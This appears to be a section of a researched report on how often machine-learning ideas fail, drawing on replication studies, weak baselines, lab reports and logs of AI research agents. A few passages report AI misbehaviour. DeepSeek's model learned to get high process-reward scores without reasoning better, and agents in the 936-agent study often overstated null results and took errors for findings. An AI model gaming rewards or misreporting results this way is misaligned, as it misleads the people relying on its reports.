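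Gundersen's team did a larger study, in which they reran the original code when it was available and wrote their own when it wasn't. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 needed data or hardware that the team couldn't get, so they attempted 22 and spent at most 40 hours on each. They fully reproduced six papers and partly reproduced five. For another six, every experiment they completed disagreed with the original, and for the last five they got no result. They at least partly reproduced 6 of the 7 papers that came with code and data (86%), but only 5 of the 15 that came with data alone (33%).

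The overall success rate of 50% is hard to interpret. The team counted a paper as fully reproduced if every experiment they completed agreed with the original, and for one such paper they completed only one of ten experiments. On the other hand, they finished all the experiments within 40 hours for only three papers, so some of the failures might have become successes with more time.

In a 2019 study, Raff tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 63.5%. The rate rose to 84% after he contacted the authors. This suggests that many rebuilds fail because the paper leaves out a detail the authors could supply. Such failures are weak evidence about whether the method works.

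### Neural recommenders and simple methods

Research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, shows that a method can do poorly in a fair comparison even when its published results can be reproduced. By the late 2010s, neural networks dominated this research. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that used deep learning to choose a short list of items for each user. They asked those papers' authors for missing code and data and waited 30 days, but could reproduce only 7 of the 18.

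They then compared these seven networks with simple methods, such as recommending items similar to those a user already liked. They ran each network with the settings reported as best in its original paper, and tried 35 combinations of settings for each simple method on each dataset. Simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. The seventh beat the simple methods by 10% to 20%, but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

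On one dataset, the best method was to recommend the same popular items to everyone. Its top five included the item the user had chosen 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural network. Another network had beaten other methods by a huge margin on a film dataset, but popular films were far more common in its authors' test data than they would be in a random selection. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues selected the test data at random, that network also lost to the list of popular items.

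Weak baselines can spread from paper to paper. Later researchers used one of the seven networks as a standard baseline, although simple methods beat it on one of its two datasets and a linear model from 2011 beat it on the other. A new network that beats this baseline may therefore be no better than the linear model.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up covering the same years, found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible networks. Its sample probably overlaps with the earlier study's, so the two counts shouldn't be added together. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) again found untuned baselines, this time in papers on a newer family of recommenders. None of the papers it examined had shared the code for their baselines,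 so readers couldn't easily check the tuning.

### Changes to the Transformer

Most language models use a network design called the Transformer, and researchers have proposed many changes to it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) implemented many of these changes in one codebase. They trained each version on the same data with almost the same settings, and tried to match the original Transformer in either size or amount of computation. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement.

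Their results list 51 variants, of which 15 ended training with a lower loss than the original. Five of those gains were tiny, at most 0.011 on a loss of 1.838. Four more came from variants that had many more parameters or needed more computing. The other six were clear gains at the same size and with the same amount of computing. Five of these six are versions of one idea, the gated linear unit, in which one part of a layer controls how much of another part passes through. The success rate depends on whether one counts variants or ideas, as it did for Marin's experiments with reformatted text.

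Some of the other 45 weren't really failures. Several variants reuse the same parameters in many layers, which makes a model much smaller and may justify a slightly higher loss. Others made the network deeper or shallower to explore the trade-off between the two.

Each change might have needed its own settings, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two improved on the first attempt. The best reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the original Transformer's 2.182 at the same stage. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change shouldn't depend on delicate tuning. That is a reasonable standard for engineers who want something that works the first time, but an idea that needs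 careful tuning can still be true.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes. They trained a standard model of 1.2 billion parameters and a version with each change, using the same text and settings, and compared average scores on 12 tests. They trained the standard model three times to see how much its score varied by chance, and found a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

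Six of the 19 changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, seven were too close to call, and six did worse. Two changes passed a stricter threshold, which Zhao, Lu and colleagues used to allow for lucky results among 19 comparisons. When they tried to train larger models, with 3 billion parameters, one of those two changes made training break down in all three attempts.

Seven changes that had beaten the baseline at the smaller model size completed training at the larger one, and all seven beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The team trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky run could have inflated all seven gains. But the gains are several times the chance variation at the smaller size, so at least some of them are probably real.

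One of the seven was QK-Norm, the change that finally stopped the loss spikes in Marin's 32-billion-parameter model. It missed the stricter threshold at the smaller size, so a failure count based on that threshold would include it even though it had already worked in a large training run.

How bad a change looked also depended on the measure. One change raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut the average test score by 16 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at the loss might have thought the change had nearly succeeded and kept working on it.

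### How tuning the baseline removes a reported gain

Papers on new optimisers often report that they train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a study from the Marin project, tested ten alternatives against a carefully tuned AdamW. They defined the speed-up as

speed-up = D_AdamW / D_new

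where D_new is the number of tokens the new optimiser needs to reach a certain loss and D_AdamW is the number AdamW needs to reach the same loss. To find D_AdamW, they trained models with AdamW on different amounts of text and fitted a curve to the results.

Many papers that compare a new optimiser with AdamW copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, in which the learning rate peaks at 0.0006. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that changing this one number could make AdamW twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters. Suppose a paper reports a twofold speed-up because its new optimiser reaches some loss after 1 billion tokens and AdamW reaches it after 2 billion. If a better learning rate made AdamW twice as fast, AdamW would also need only 1 billion tokens, and the new optimiser would offer no speed-up.

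In general,

true speed-up = reported speed-up / speed-up from tuning the baseline

A reported twofold speed-up over AdamW would fall to 1.4 times if tuning made AdamW 1.43 times as fast, and to 1.1 times if tuning made it 1.82 times as fast.

Comparing a new optimiser with AdamW at AdamW's settings isn't fair, because the two may work best with different settings. The optimiser Lion, for example, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best with about 0.1. Wen, Hall and colleagues therefore tuned each optimiser separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept each change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. For AdamW on their smallest model, a longer warm-up and smaller batches of text reduced the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. The best learning rate was 0.008, about 13 times the rate in the GPT-3 recipe.

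With models of up to 520 million parameters, seven of the ten alternatives were faster than AdamW, but none was more than 1.4 times as fast. Two others, Lion and Adam-mini, roughly matched AdamW's speed while using less memory, as their inventors intended. Sophia gave no significant speed-up. At 1.2 billion parameters, the three alternatives tested were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

The history of two of these optimisers supports the idea that weak baselines inflated the claims. Soap's inventors tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speed-up of 1.4 was among the closest to what Wen, Hall and colleagues measured. Sophia's inventors also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their baseline was still weak because their software didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made an unusually low rate look best.

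A retest can understate a new method's advantage by tuning the method badly. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that this explains why the speed-up over AdamW, the standard optimiser, seemed to shrink as models grew. The best settings change with model size, and a full search on a large model takes too much computing, so researchers need rules for scaling the settings up. Qiu and colleagues derived such rules for Muon, Soap and a related optimiser. With these rules, all three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly vanished when the rules were wrong. Small errors matter because a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the estimated computing.

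Wen, Hall and colleagues predicted the best settings for their largest models from results on smaller ones. They checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. If it was less accurate for Muon and Soap, their comparison would have favoured AdamW, and their speed-up of 1.1 times would be too low. Either way, both teams found speed-ups, but neither found one close to 2 times.

### Reinforcement learning for language models

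Many recent papers use reinforcement learning to improve how language models reason. The model attempts many questions, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that earn a reward. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated models that other teams had trained this way, using the same software and hardware for all of them and suitable settings for each. They didn't repeat the training, so their results show whether each finished model was better, but not whether the method would work again.

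Chance plays a large part in these scores. AIME 2024, a popular test, has 30 competition mathematics questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model repeatedly with different random seeds, its scores on small tests like this one typically varied by 5 points or more. A team that runs the test once can easily mistake luck for an improvement, so Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on each of the smallest tests.

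Ten of the models had started from small models that already reasoned well because they had learned to imitate a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged that further reinforcement learning had produced robust, significant improvements in only one of the ten, DeepScaleR. The other nine should not all be counted as failures. Two came from a project meant to shorten answers rather than make them more accurate. Another, FastCuRL, scored higher than its starting model on all six tests and higher than DeepScaleR on three. Hochlehnert and colleagues considered its gains modest because they didn't carry over significantly to the newer AIME 2025.

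Reinforcement learning helped much more when the starting model hadn't already learned to reason. One such model with 7 billion parameters improved from 64% to 79% on 500 mathematics problems. But the developer's own version, trained to follow instructions, scored 83%, so the gain looks less impressive.

Mistakes in measuring the starting model can also create an apparent gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, some of which reported improvements from random rewards or from a single training example. In most of them, the starting model's reported score was much lower than in its developer's own results or in standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly tested starting model. The analysis isn't fully independent of Hochlehnert's, since Prabhu worked on both.

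*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that surprising results can also depend on the model and task. Learning from one example, for instance, may therefore work for one model and fail for another.

In other cases the gain survives a fair comparison. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, with the simpler method of training the model on its own correct answers. GRPO generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Even after the simpler method was tuned, GRPO's accuracy was 8 to 11 points higher on the main test, including when it generated no more answers than the simpler method did.

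Refinements of GRPO did less well in one small experiment. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested four variants on a 1-billion-parameter model. They averaged between 49.7% and 53.7% accuracy, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The best variant was ahead of it by only 0.3 points in one run and 1.8 in the other, about as much as two runs of the same variant could differ. The prompt mattered far more. Training more than doubled accuracy when the prompt included three solved examples, but barely improved it when the prompt contained only the question. Two short runs per variant can't rule out a small benefit from any of them.

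It makes sense that GRPO would pass a test that its refinements fail, because the refinements have to beat a stronger baseline, as new ideas at Bing do.

### What retests add to the failure rate

The table gives two failure rates for each of the main equal-conditions studies, one by a lenient standard and one by a strict standard.

| Study | Methods tested | Failed by a lenient standard | Failed by a strict standard |
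|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 7 neural recommenders | 6 (86%) often lost to simple methods | 7 (100%) didn't consistently beat every tuned non-neural method |
| Narang and colleagues | 51 Transformer variants | 36 (71%) had no lower final loss | 45 (88%) had no clear gain at the same size and cost |
| Wen, Hall and colleagues | 10 optimisers | 3 (30%) were no faster than AdamW | 10 (100%) were less than twice as fast |
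| Zhao, Lu and colleagues | 19 Transformer changes | 13 (68%) were not clearly above chance variation | 17 (89%) missed the threshold for 19 comparisons |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 10 models with further reinforcement learning | 7 (70%) showed no notable gain | 9 (90%) showed no robust gain |

The inventors of most of these methods had tested them and judged them worth publishing, and reviewers had accepted many of them, including all seven recommenders. These methods' failures are therefore in addition to the ideas that researchers dropped before publication.

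The researcher in the first example piloted 40 ideas, and 28 failed to beat the baseline, a failure rate of 70%. If a well-tuned baseline removed the gain from half of the other 12, 34 ideas would have failed, or 85%. The true correction could be larger or smaller, since the retests differ in how many gains disappear.

Poor tuning may also have hidden some good ideas among the 28, which would lower the rate. But researchers usually spend more effort on their own method than on the baseline, so tuning mistakes probably create more false successes than false failures.

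Like the live product tests, these studies cover only ideas that people had already selected, so the failure rate for all machine-learning ideas is probably higher than the rates in the table.

### Objections to the retests

People may be retesting the methods they already suspect. This is a fair criticism of the analysis by Chandak and colleagues, which covered seven papers that had attracted a lot of attention, partly because some of their claims were so surprising. It applies less to the recommender study, which included every relevant paper from four conference series, though its authors chose the field after earlier work had raised doubts about it. Zhao, Lu and colleagues say their 19 changes aren't a random sample.

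Retests also have their own publication bias. A paper showing that a popular method doesn't work is easier to publish than one confirming that it does, and titles such as "A Worrying Analysis" suggest that negative results attract readers. A retest in which every method held up might never be published.

A retest may also put a method in a setting its inventors never intended. One change that did badly in Zhao, Lu and colleagues' tests had worked in a much larger model, in a fuller version that their code couldn't reproduce. Semenov and colleagues found that the optimiser Mars beat Muon, while Wen, Hall and colleagues, who compared many of the same optimisers at about the same time, found the reverse. Wen's team thinks the main reason is that Semenov's team used much smaller batches of text, which suit Mars. Both rankings could be right for their own settings, and counting failures from either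 study alone would be misleading.

This objection has limits, because inventors often make broad claims. If a paper presents a method as a better way to train language models in general, a failure at an ordinary model size can reasonably count against that claim. But a claim that the method helps with small batches can only be tested with small batches.

A small real gain isn't a failure. An optimiser that is 1.1 times as fast as AdamW needs about 9% fewer tokens, which could save a lot of money on a large training run. However, Wen, Hall and colleagues mainly measured speed in tokens, and optimisers such as Muon also need extra calculations at each step. Efficient code can keep this extra work below 10%, but at nearly 10% it would cancel almost all of the saving. Whether Muon succeeded at that model size therefore depends partly on how efficient its code is.

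## What researchers and laboratories say about their unpublished failures

Retests can only examine published methods. Much of the evidence about ideas dropped before publication comes from the researchers themselves. The most useful account would come from a named person, give a count or a percentage, and make clear whether it refers to experiments, ideas or projects, but few accounts do all of this. Most researchers who discuss their failures say that ideas often fail, but not how often.

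### Failure rates that researchers have quoted

One of the few percentages comes from Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer* (2025), an interview with two senior Google researchers. When the interviewer asked how often improvements that look good separately fail to work together, Shazeer replied, "It happens 50% of the time."

Shazeer's 50% was probably a rough estimate, and it covers only a late stage of research. Dean added that most ideas never get that far because their first experiment goes badly or shows too little gain over the baseline. Researchers test the promising ones at a larger scale, then combine those that still look good.

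It is also unclear what the 50% refers to. It could mean that half of the individual improvements stop working when combined with others, or that half of the combinations fail. Suppose a combination of five improvements fails whenever at least one of them does, and each is equally likely to fail, independently of the others. A 50% failure rate for combinations would then mean that each improvement fails only 13% of the time.

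Jason Wei writes in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that a researcher can have "tens of failed projects per year" and still succeed by producing a seminal work every few years. This describes what is possible rather than anyone's actual record, and it doesn't give a failure rate because Wei doesn't say how many projects succeed. The projects may also be small. A researcher with thirty failed projects a year, done one at a time, would have less than two working weeks for each. Participants in Si and colleagues' study spent an average of 103 hours carrying out a single idea, which is longer than that.

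Wei mainly argues that people judge researchers by their best few works rather than their average, which gives researchers a good reason to try long shots.

In a published list of lessons from machine-learning research, the AI researcher Leo Gao advises researchers to assume that a surprising result in their own experiment is 80% likely to be a bug until they have shown otherwise. The figure is a rule of thumb for how suspicious to be of such results, not an estimate of how often research ideas fail.

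Gao makes three claims about ideas, without numbers: most techniques that sound intuitively plausible don't work, most techniques look good only against a weak baseline, and a good idea can take many tries before it works. The first two fit the retests of Transformer changes and optimisers fairly well. The third means that some recorded failures are good ideas that someone gave up on too early. If each try at a good idea has an independent 20% chance of working, a researcher who gives up after three failed tries will abandon about half of her good ideas, while one who gives up after ten will abandon about 11%. But making more tries also produces more false positives, as with grad student descent.

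The table shows what each of these statements counts.

| Speaker | Statement | Unit | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer | 50% fail | Combinations of promising improvements, or the improvements in them | Which of the two it is |
| Dean | Most don't get as far as being combined | Ideas given a first experiment | A number |
| Wei | Tens can fail each year | Projects | The number that succeed |
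| Gao | 80% are likely to be bugs | Surprising experimental results | A count behind the figure |
| Gao | Most don't work | Techniques that sound plausible | A number |

These figures can't be averaged, and none of them gives the share of all ideas that fail.

Other researchers at large laboratories have described the problem without giving figures. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, Trenton Bricken of Anthropic called the number of experiments needed to get a meaningful result "crazy". Sholto Douglas, then at Google, said researchers have long lists of ideas and the hard part is choosing which to pursue.

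Douglas also guessed that ten times as much computing would make Google's Gemini programme about five times as fast. If computing is that scarce, many ideas on those lists are probably never tested. A failure rate that included them would partly reflect the shortage of computing.

### Why researchers' recollections can mislead

People easily forget ideas they dropped within an hour. Suppose a researcher tries 50 ideas in a year and 5 of them work. She remembers all 5 successes because she spent months writing papers about them, but she forgets 30 of the 45 failures. She will honestly report a failure rate of 75% when the true rate is 90%.

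Quick experiments make failures harder to count. Shazeer considers it ideal, and achievable at small scale, to think of an idea in the morning and have initial results the same day. Someone who works like this could try hundreds of ideas a year, and would need a log to know how many had failed. Published papers wouldn't help much with the count. Alex Irpan complained in 2016 that machine-learning researchers normally publish a few good settings and none of those that failed.

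Other habits make failure sound more common. A successful researcher may talk about failures to seem modest, or to reassure students whose experiments aren't working. Lawrence Chan's stories of dropped projects come from *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*, which Chan wrote to persuade newcomers to run experiments sooner. In one, Chan put off nearly all the work on a project for a month and a half because the details were tedious. The stories are specific and believable, but Chan chose them to illustrate mistakes, so they can't show how often Chan's projects failed.

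Researchers also have reasons to stress success, especially when looking for a job. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Ethan Perez tells researchers to treat every experiment as a win if they learn from it, to help them cope with "the inevitable many cases where your experiment fails". In the same guide, he lists what he looks for in collaborators and gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly. One sign of this ability is that a number goes up when the collaborator tries to raise it, so a junior researcher who wants to work with Perez has a reason to emphasize successful experiments.

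Wei says that interviews for AI research jobs tend to punish mistakes severely, which gives candidates another reason to leave out their failures. The same person might therefore describe a very different failure rate to students than to an employer, without saying anything false to either. A laboratory that is raising money has a similar incentive to leave out its failures.

### Technical reports that list failed attempts

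Some laboratories describe failed attempts in the reports on their models. These accounts are more useful than recollections because they usually name the idea and explain what went wrong. The best-known example is probably *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason. Its section on "unsuccessful attempts" describes two failed attempts.

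The first was a process reward model, which scores each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a particular step was correct. The model being trained also learned to get high scores without reasoning better. Retraining the scorer to prevent this would have taken more computing and complicated the process. The method was still good at choosing the best of several answers, but DeepSeek decided its advantages were too small for the extra computing it needed.

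The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go. The program explores several possible continuations, and another network, the value model, estimates which are most promising. Text has far more possible continuations than a game of Go, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand at each point, but the model could then get stuck on a mediocre solution. DeepSeek also had difficulty training a value model good enough for the reasoning model to keep improving through its own searches.

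DeepSeek warns that these failures don't show that either method can't produce a good reasoning model. Its successful method, reinforcement learning, also failed at first, which is a good reason to take the warning seriously. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and they consistently failed to improve meaningfully on AIME, the mathematics test described earlier. The method worked when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. If the team had stopped after the small models, it might have listed reinforcement learning as a third failure.

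Even the failure of the small models was less general than it seemed. DeepSeek later trained a different 7-billion-parameter model, specialised in mathematics, with about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that the model's original developer had trained to follow instructions. The result therefore seems to depend on which model is trained as well as on its size.

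DeepSeek also kept a change that made its model's scores slightly worse. Li and Chen note in their history of the project that the change rewarded the model for sticking to one language, which made the answers easier to read. It would count as a failure in a tally based only on test scores.

*Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, shows how much a failure can depend on the set-up. The team tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varied outputs so that it keeps exploring. With the bonus, variety still fell when a small model trained only on mathematics, but it grew out of control when the training data also included programming problems. Mistral instead loosened a limit on how much training can raise the probability of unlikely words, which worked better in both cases.

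Mistral also found that a penalty for moving too far from the original model mostly hindered training. DeepSeek used a similar penalty when training R1, but regularly replaced the reference model with a more recent version. A list that recorded only that the penalty failed would omit this difference.

*SuperRL* (2025) has an appendix on failed attempts to combine reinforcement learning with answers written by experts. One idea was to add an expert's answer to the group of answers that the model generates for each question in GRPO. The team tried two versions, and in both the model's accuracy declined steadily throughout training. The team also reports that many of its other attempts brought no meaningful improvement or made things worse, but doesn't say how many.

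None of these reports gives the total number of ideas the team tried. DeepSeek described two failures, but it could have tried five ideas or five hundred. The two are also unlikely to be typical, since DeepSeek chose them to provide insights for other researchers. Process reward models and tree search were both well-known approaches that other teams might have wanted to try. DeepSeek would have been much less likely to report a badly chosen learning rate or an idea that failed within an hour.

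### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Laboratories sometimes also explain why they have moved away from a whole research direction. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, announced that it was giving lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. The team had said in an earlier update that its two main goals were to scale up these tools and understand them better.

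A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity using a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped each unit would correspond to a concept people could understand, such as an intention to cause harm. This is hard to check directly because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether the tool helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on about 3,850 from different sources, including requests disguised in ways the detectors hadn't seen. The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all of the model's internal activity at once.

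The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector using a single autoencoder unit couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 units did well on familiar kinds of requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity than on the original, which suggests that the autoencoder was losing relevant information.

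The autoencoders did help the team find misleading differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless examples. Smith and colleagues point out that fixing these differences may have made the comparison slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the linear probe might otherwise have learned to rely on the formatting.

This experiment alone wouldn't have made the team change course. Other groups had also reported negative results, and Smith and colleagues thought that a major advance should have produced more clear successes by then. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks that had at first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

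Selective publication may have made research on sparse autoencoders look better than it was. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* remarks that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on practical tasks at the time. Smith and colleagues released their own results as informal notes because they didn't think them suited to a paper. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues referred to a growing number of negative results. In their own test on artificial data with known features, autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

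One critic replied that the experiment on harmful requests mainly tested whether detectors generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts. That assumption could be false even if autoencoders find the right concepts. Smith and colleagues partly accept this point, since they say the model may not represent harmful intent as a single basic concept. The objection weakens the experiment as evidence about what autoencoders find, but it doesn't make autoencoders more useful for detecting harmful requests.

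The direction was only a partial failure. The hope that autoencoders would soon transform the field failed, but some ideas within the direction worked, including the extra training on chat data. Smith and colleagues expected autoencoders to remain useful for investigating strange behaviour in models, and they didn't rule out returning to the direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, who leads the team, described a broader move away from trying to understand models completely and towards methods that researchers can test on practical tasks.

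A laboratory pursues only a few directions of this size at a time, so estimating how often they fail would take many such cases. Deciding when one has failed is also difficult. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental problem from one that more work could fix.

### Workshops for negative results

Ordinary conferences publish few failures, so some researchers have organised events to discuss failed ideas. The early workshops in the best-known series, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", covered beautiful ideas that disappointed and gaps between theory and practice. Irpan had described the same disappointment in 2016, quoting a professor who told a student that a theory was "too beautiful for it not to work".

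For a workshop in December 2022, the organisers asked authors to state a hypothesis about deep learning and then show by experiment that it was false. They also encouraged authors to investigate why the idea hadn't worked. The organisers argued that researchers could learn more from such results than from another small improvement in a benchmark score.

These papers can't provide a failure rate because the workshop asked for failures. They also aren't a representative sample of failures, because an author needs a hypothesis that sounded plausible, an experiment good enough to count against it, and the patience to write up the failure, and reviewers then choose among the submissions. Our researcher's learning-rate schedule, dropped after an afternoon's pilot, would almost certainly not be among the papers.

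Researchers who know why their idea failed have a better chance of writing an interesting paper than those who saw no improvement and never found out why. Counting the explanations in workshop papers would therefore make failures seem easier to explain than they usually are.

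## How often AI research agents' ideas fail in their own logs

An AI research agent's failures are much easier to count than a person's because the software can save every run, including those that fail within minutes. Across five systems with published counts, about 70% to 98% of the ideas tested failed. The range is wide partly because the systems tried different kinds of ideas and defined success differently.

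### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a short program that has a coding agent try to improve the training of a small language model. The agent changes the training code, trains the model for at most five minutes and measures the validation loss, the model's error on text kept out of training. According to *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle*, a news article, the agent keeps a change only if the loss falls, and the changed code becomes the baseline for the next attempt.

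Karpathy let the agent work for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. He then applied all 20 to a model twice as deep. The time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell about 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now* (2026).

Shorter runs of the same program kept a larger share of their changes. A chart that Karpathy published with the code shows 15 kept changes from 83 experiments, according to *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* on Garry's List. The website The New Guard ran the program on a laptop and kept 7 of 33 changes.

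The baseline probably explains much of the difference. Karpathy had already hand-tuned the model for the two-day run and was surprised that the agent could still improve it. The laptop run started from settings meant for a far more powerful processor, so it probably had easy improvements left. A long run also uses up the easy improvements, as Bing's engineers found with their search engine.

Many of the agent's changes were small adjustments to settings, so several experiments may have tested the same idea. The source of the ideas also matters. In a later round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in another open project. It then also tried changing the network's design. Some of those changes helped, and the time fell to 1.65 hours.

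### DeepScientist's 5,000 ideas

DeepScientist, a system that Weng and colleagues described in 2025, had the harder goal of beating the best published methods on three AI tasks, one of which was detecting machine-written text. It generated about 5,000 ideas, tested about 1,100 of them, and made progress with 21. The failure rate was about 98% for the tested ideas. It was 99.6% for all the ideas generated if the 3,900 or so untested ones count as failures, though nobody knows how many of those would have worked.

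The project used more than 20,000 hours of processor time, or about 18 hours for each idea tested and 950 for each success. A much higher failure rate is practical when each test takes five minutes.

### Predictions fixed before the experiment

An agent's idea can also improve the score but fail to produce the result the agent predicted. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that studies how a simulated four-legged robot finds its way around obstacles. Before each experiment, an agent writes down the expected result and what would count against the hypothesis, and no agent can change this afterwards. The team ran two versions, one of which consulted a store of one researcher's preferences when choosing research directions.

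The results contradicted the hypothesis in 20 of 27 completed experiments by the version with the preferences, and in 19 of 27 by the other version. Autoresearch would have kept one of these failed changes, which improved the robot's score by 2.6 points but missed its threshold of 3.

The two versions had 79 experiments in total, 25 of them incomplete. The overall failure rate would be 81% if all 25 failed and 49% if all 25 succeeded.

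Some of the failures were useful. In one line of work, after two experiments failed in a row, the agents looked for the cause and found that the expert program the robot was learning from never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded frames. The third experiment used new examples that included sidestepping, and it scored 91, up from 79 at the start.

The version without the preferences also repeated itself, because each line of work had no access to the others' failures. Seven of them separately produced the same diagnosis of the expert program. Its 27 completed experiments therefore tested fewer than 27 independent ideas.

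### A society of 936 agents

The largest record comes from a 2026 study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the study's 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. About two thirds of the agents used Claude models. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, and the agents wrote 936 studies, mostly on open language models with at most 14 billion parameters.

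22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. The agents received as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, which removes one reason to hide failures. But the count covers only written-up studies, so it may omit ideas that the agents dropped earlier.

The agents' verdicts were sometimes unreliable. In 68% of 552 abstracts with null results, the agents treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. They also mistook technical faults for findings. They once plotted thousands of errors, caused by sending requests too quickly, as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

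Apparent successes could also be wrong. After an editor's warning, one agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer significant, so the agent withdrew the paper. According to Maier, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publishing them, making 32 corrections in total. Agents can therefore correct themselves, but a correction rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many claims needed correcting.

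The study also measured novelty in the agents' most popular subject, continual learning, or how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Of 125 agent studies, 20% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, and 11% proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline. Both shares were far higher among published human papers, though those had passed peer review. Most of the other 89% of agent studies diagnosed a problem without proposing a fix, so they aren't all failures.

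The agents' ideas may have been narrow partly because the agents could see one another's scores. In controlled trials, agents that saw these scores converged on ideas similar to an early high scorer instead of exploring.

### Failure rates side by side

| System | Ideas or experiments tested | Succeeded | Failure rate | What counted as success | Size of each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, two-day run | About 700 | About 20 | 97% | A lower loss than the best so far | Up to 5 minutes |
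| Autoresearch, published chart | 83 | 15 | 82% | The same | 5 minutes |
| Autoresearch, run by The New Guard | 33 | 7 | 79% | The same | 5 minutes on a laptop |
| DeepScientist | About 1,100 | 21 | 98% | Progress on the best published method | About 18 processor-hours |
| Zhang and colleagues, with preferences | 27 | 7 | 74% | The agent's own prediction held | One to three training runs |
| Zhang and colleagues, without preferences | 27 | 8 | 70% | The same | One to three training runs |
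| Society of 936 agents | 936 | About 212 | 77% | The study reported support for its main hypothesis | Mostly models of up to 14 billion parameters |

The failure rates in the table can't be used to rank the systems, because each has a different standard for success. Autoresearch would probably fail far more often if it had to beat the best published method, and DeepScientist would fail less often if any small improvement on an ordinary baseline counted as a success.

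### How useless changes pass the test

An agent that tests hundreds of ideas will appear to find improvements even if none exist. Suppose it tests 700 useless changes, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. On average, 17 or 18 will pass, which is close to the 20 that Karpathy's agent kept.

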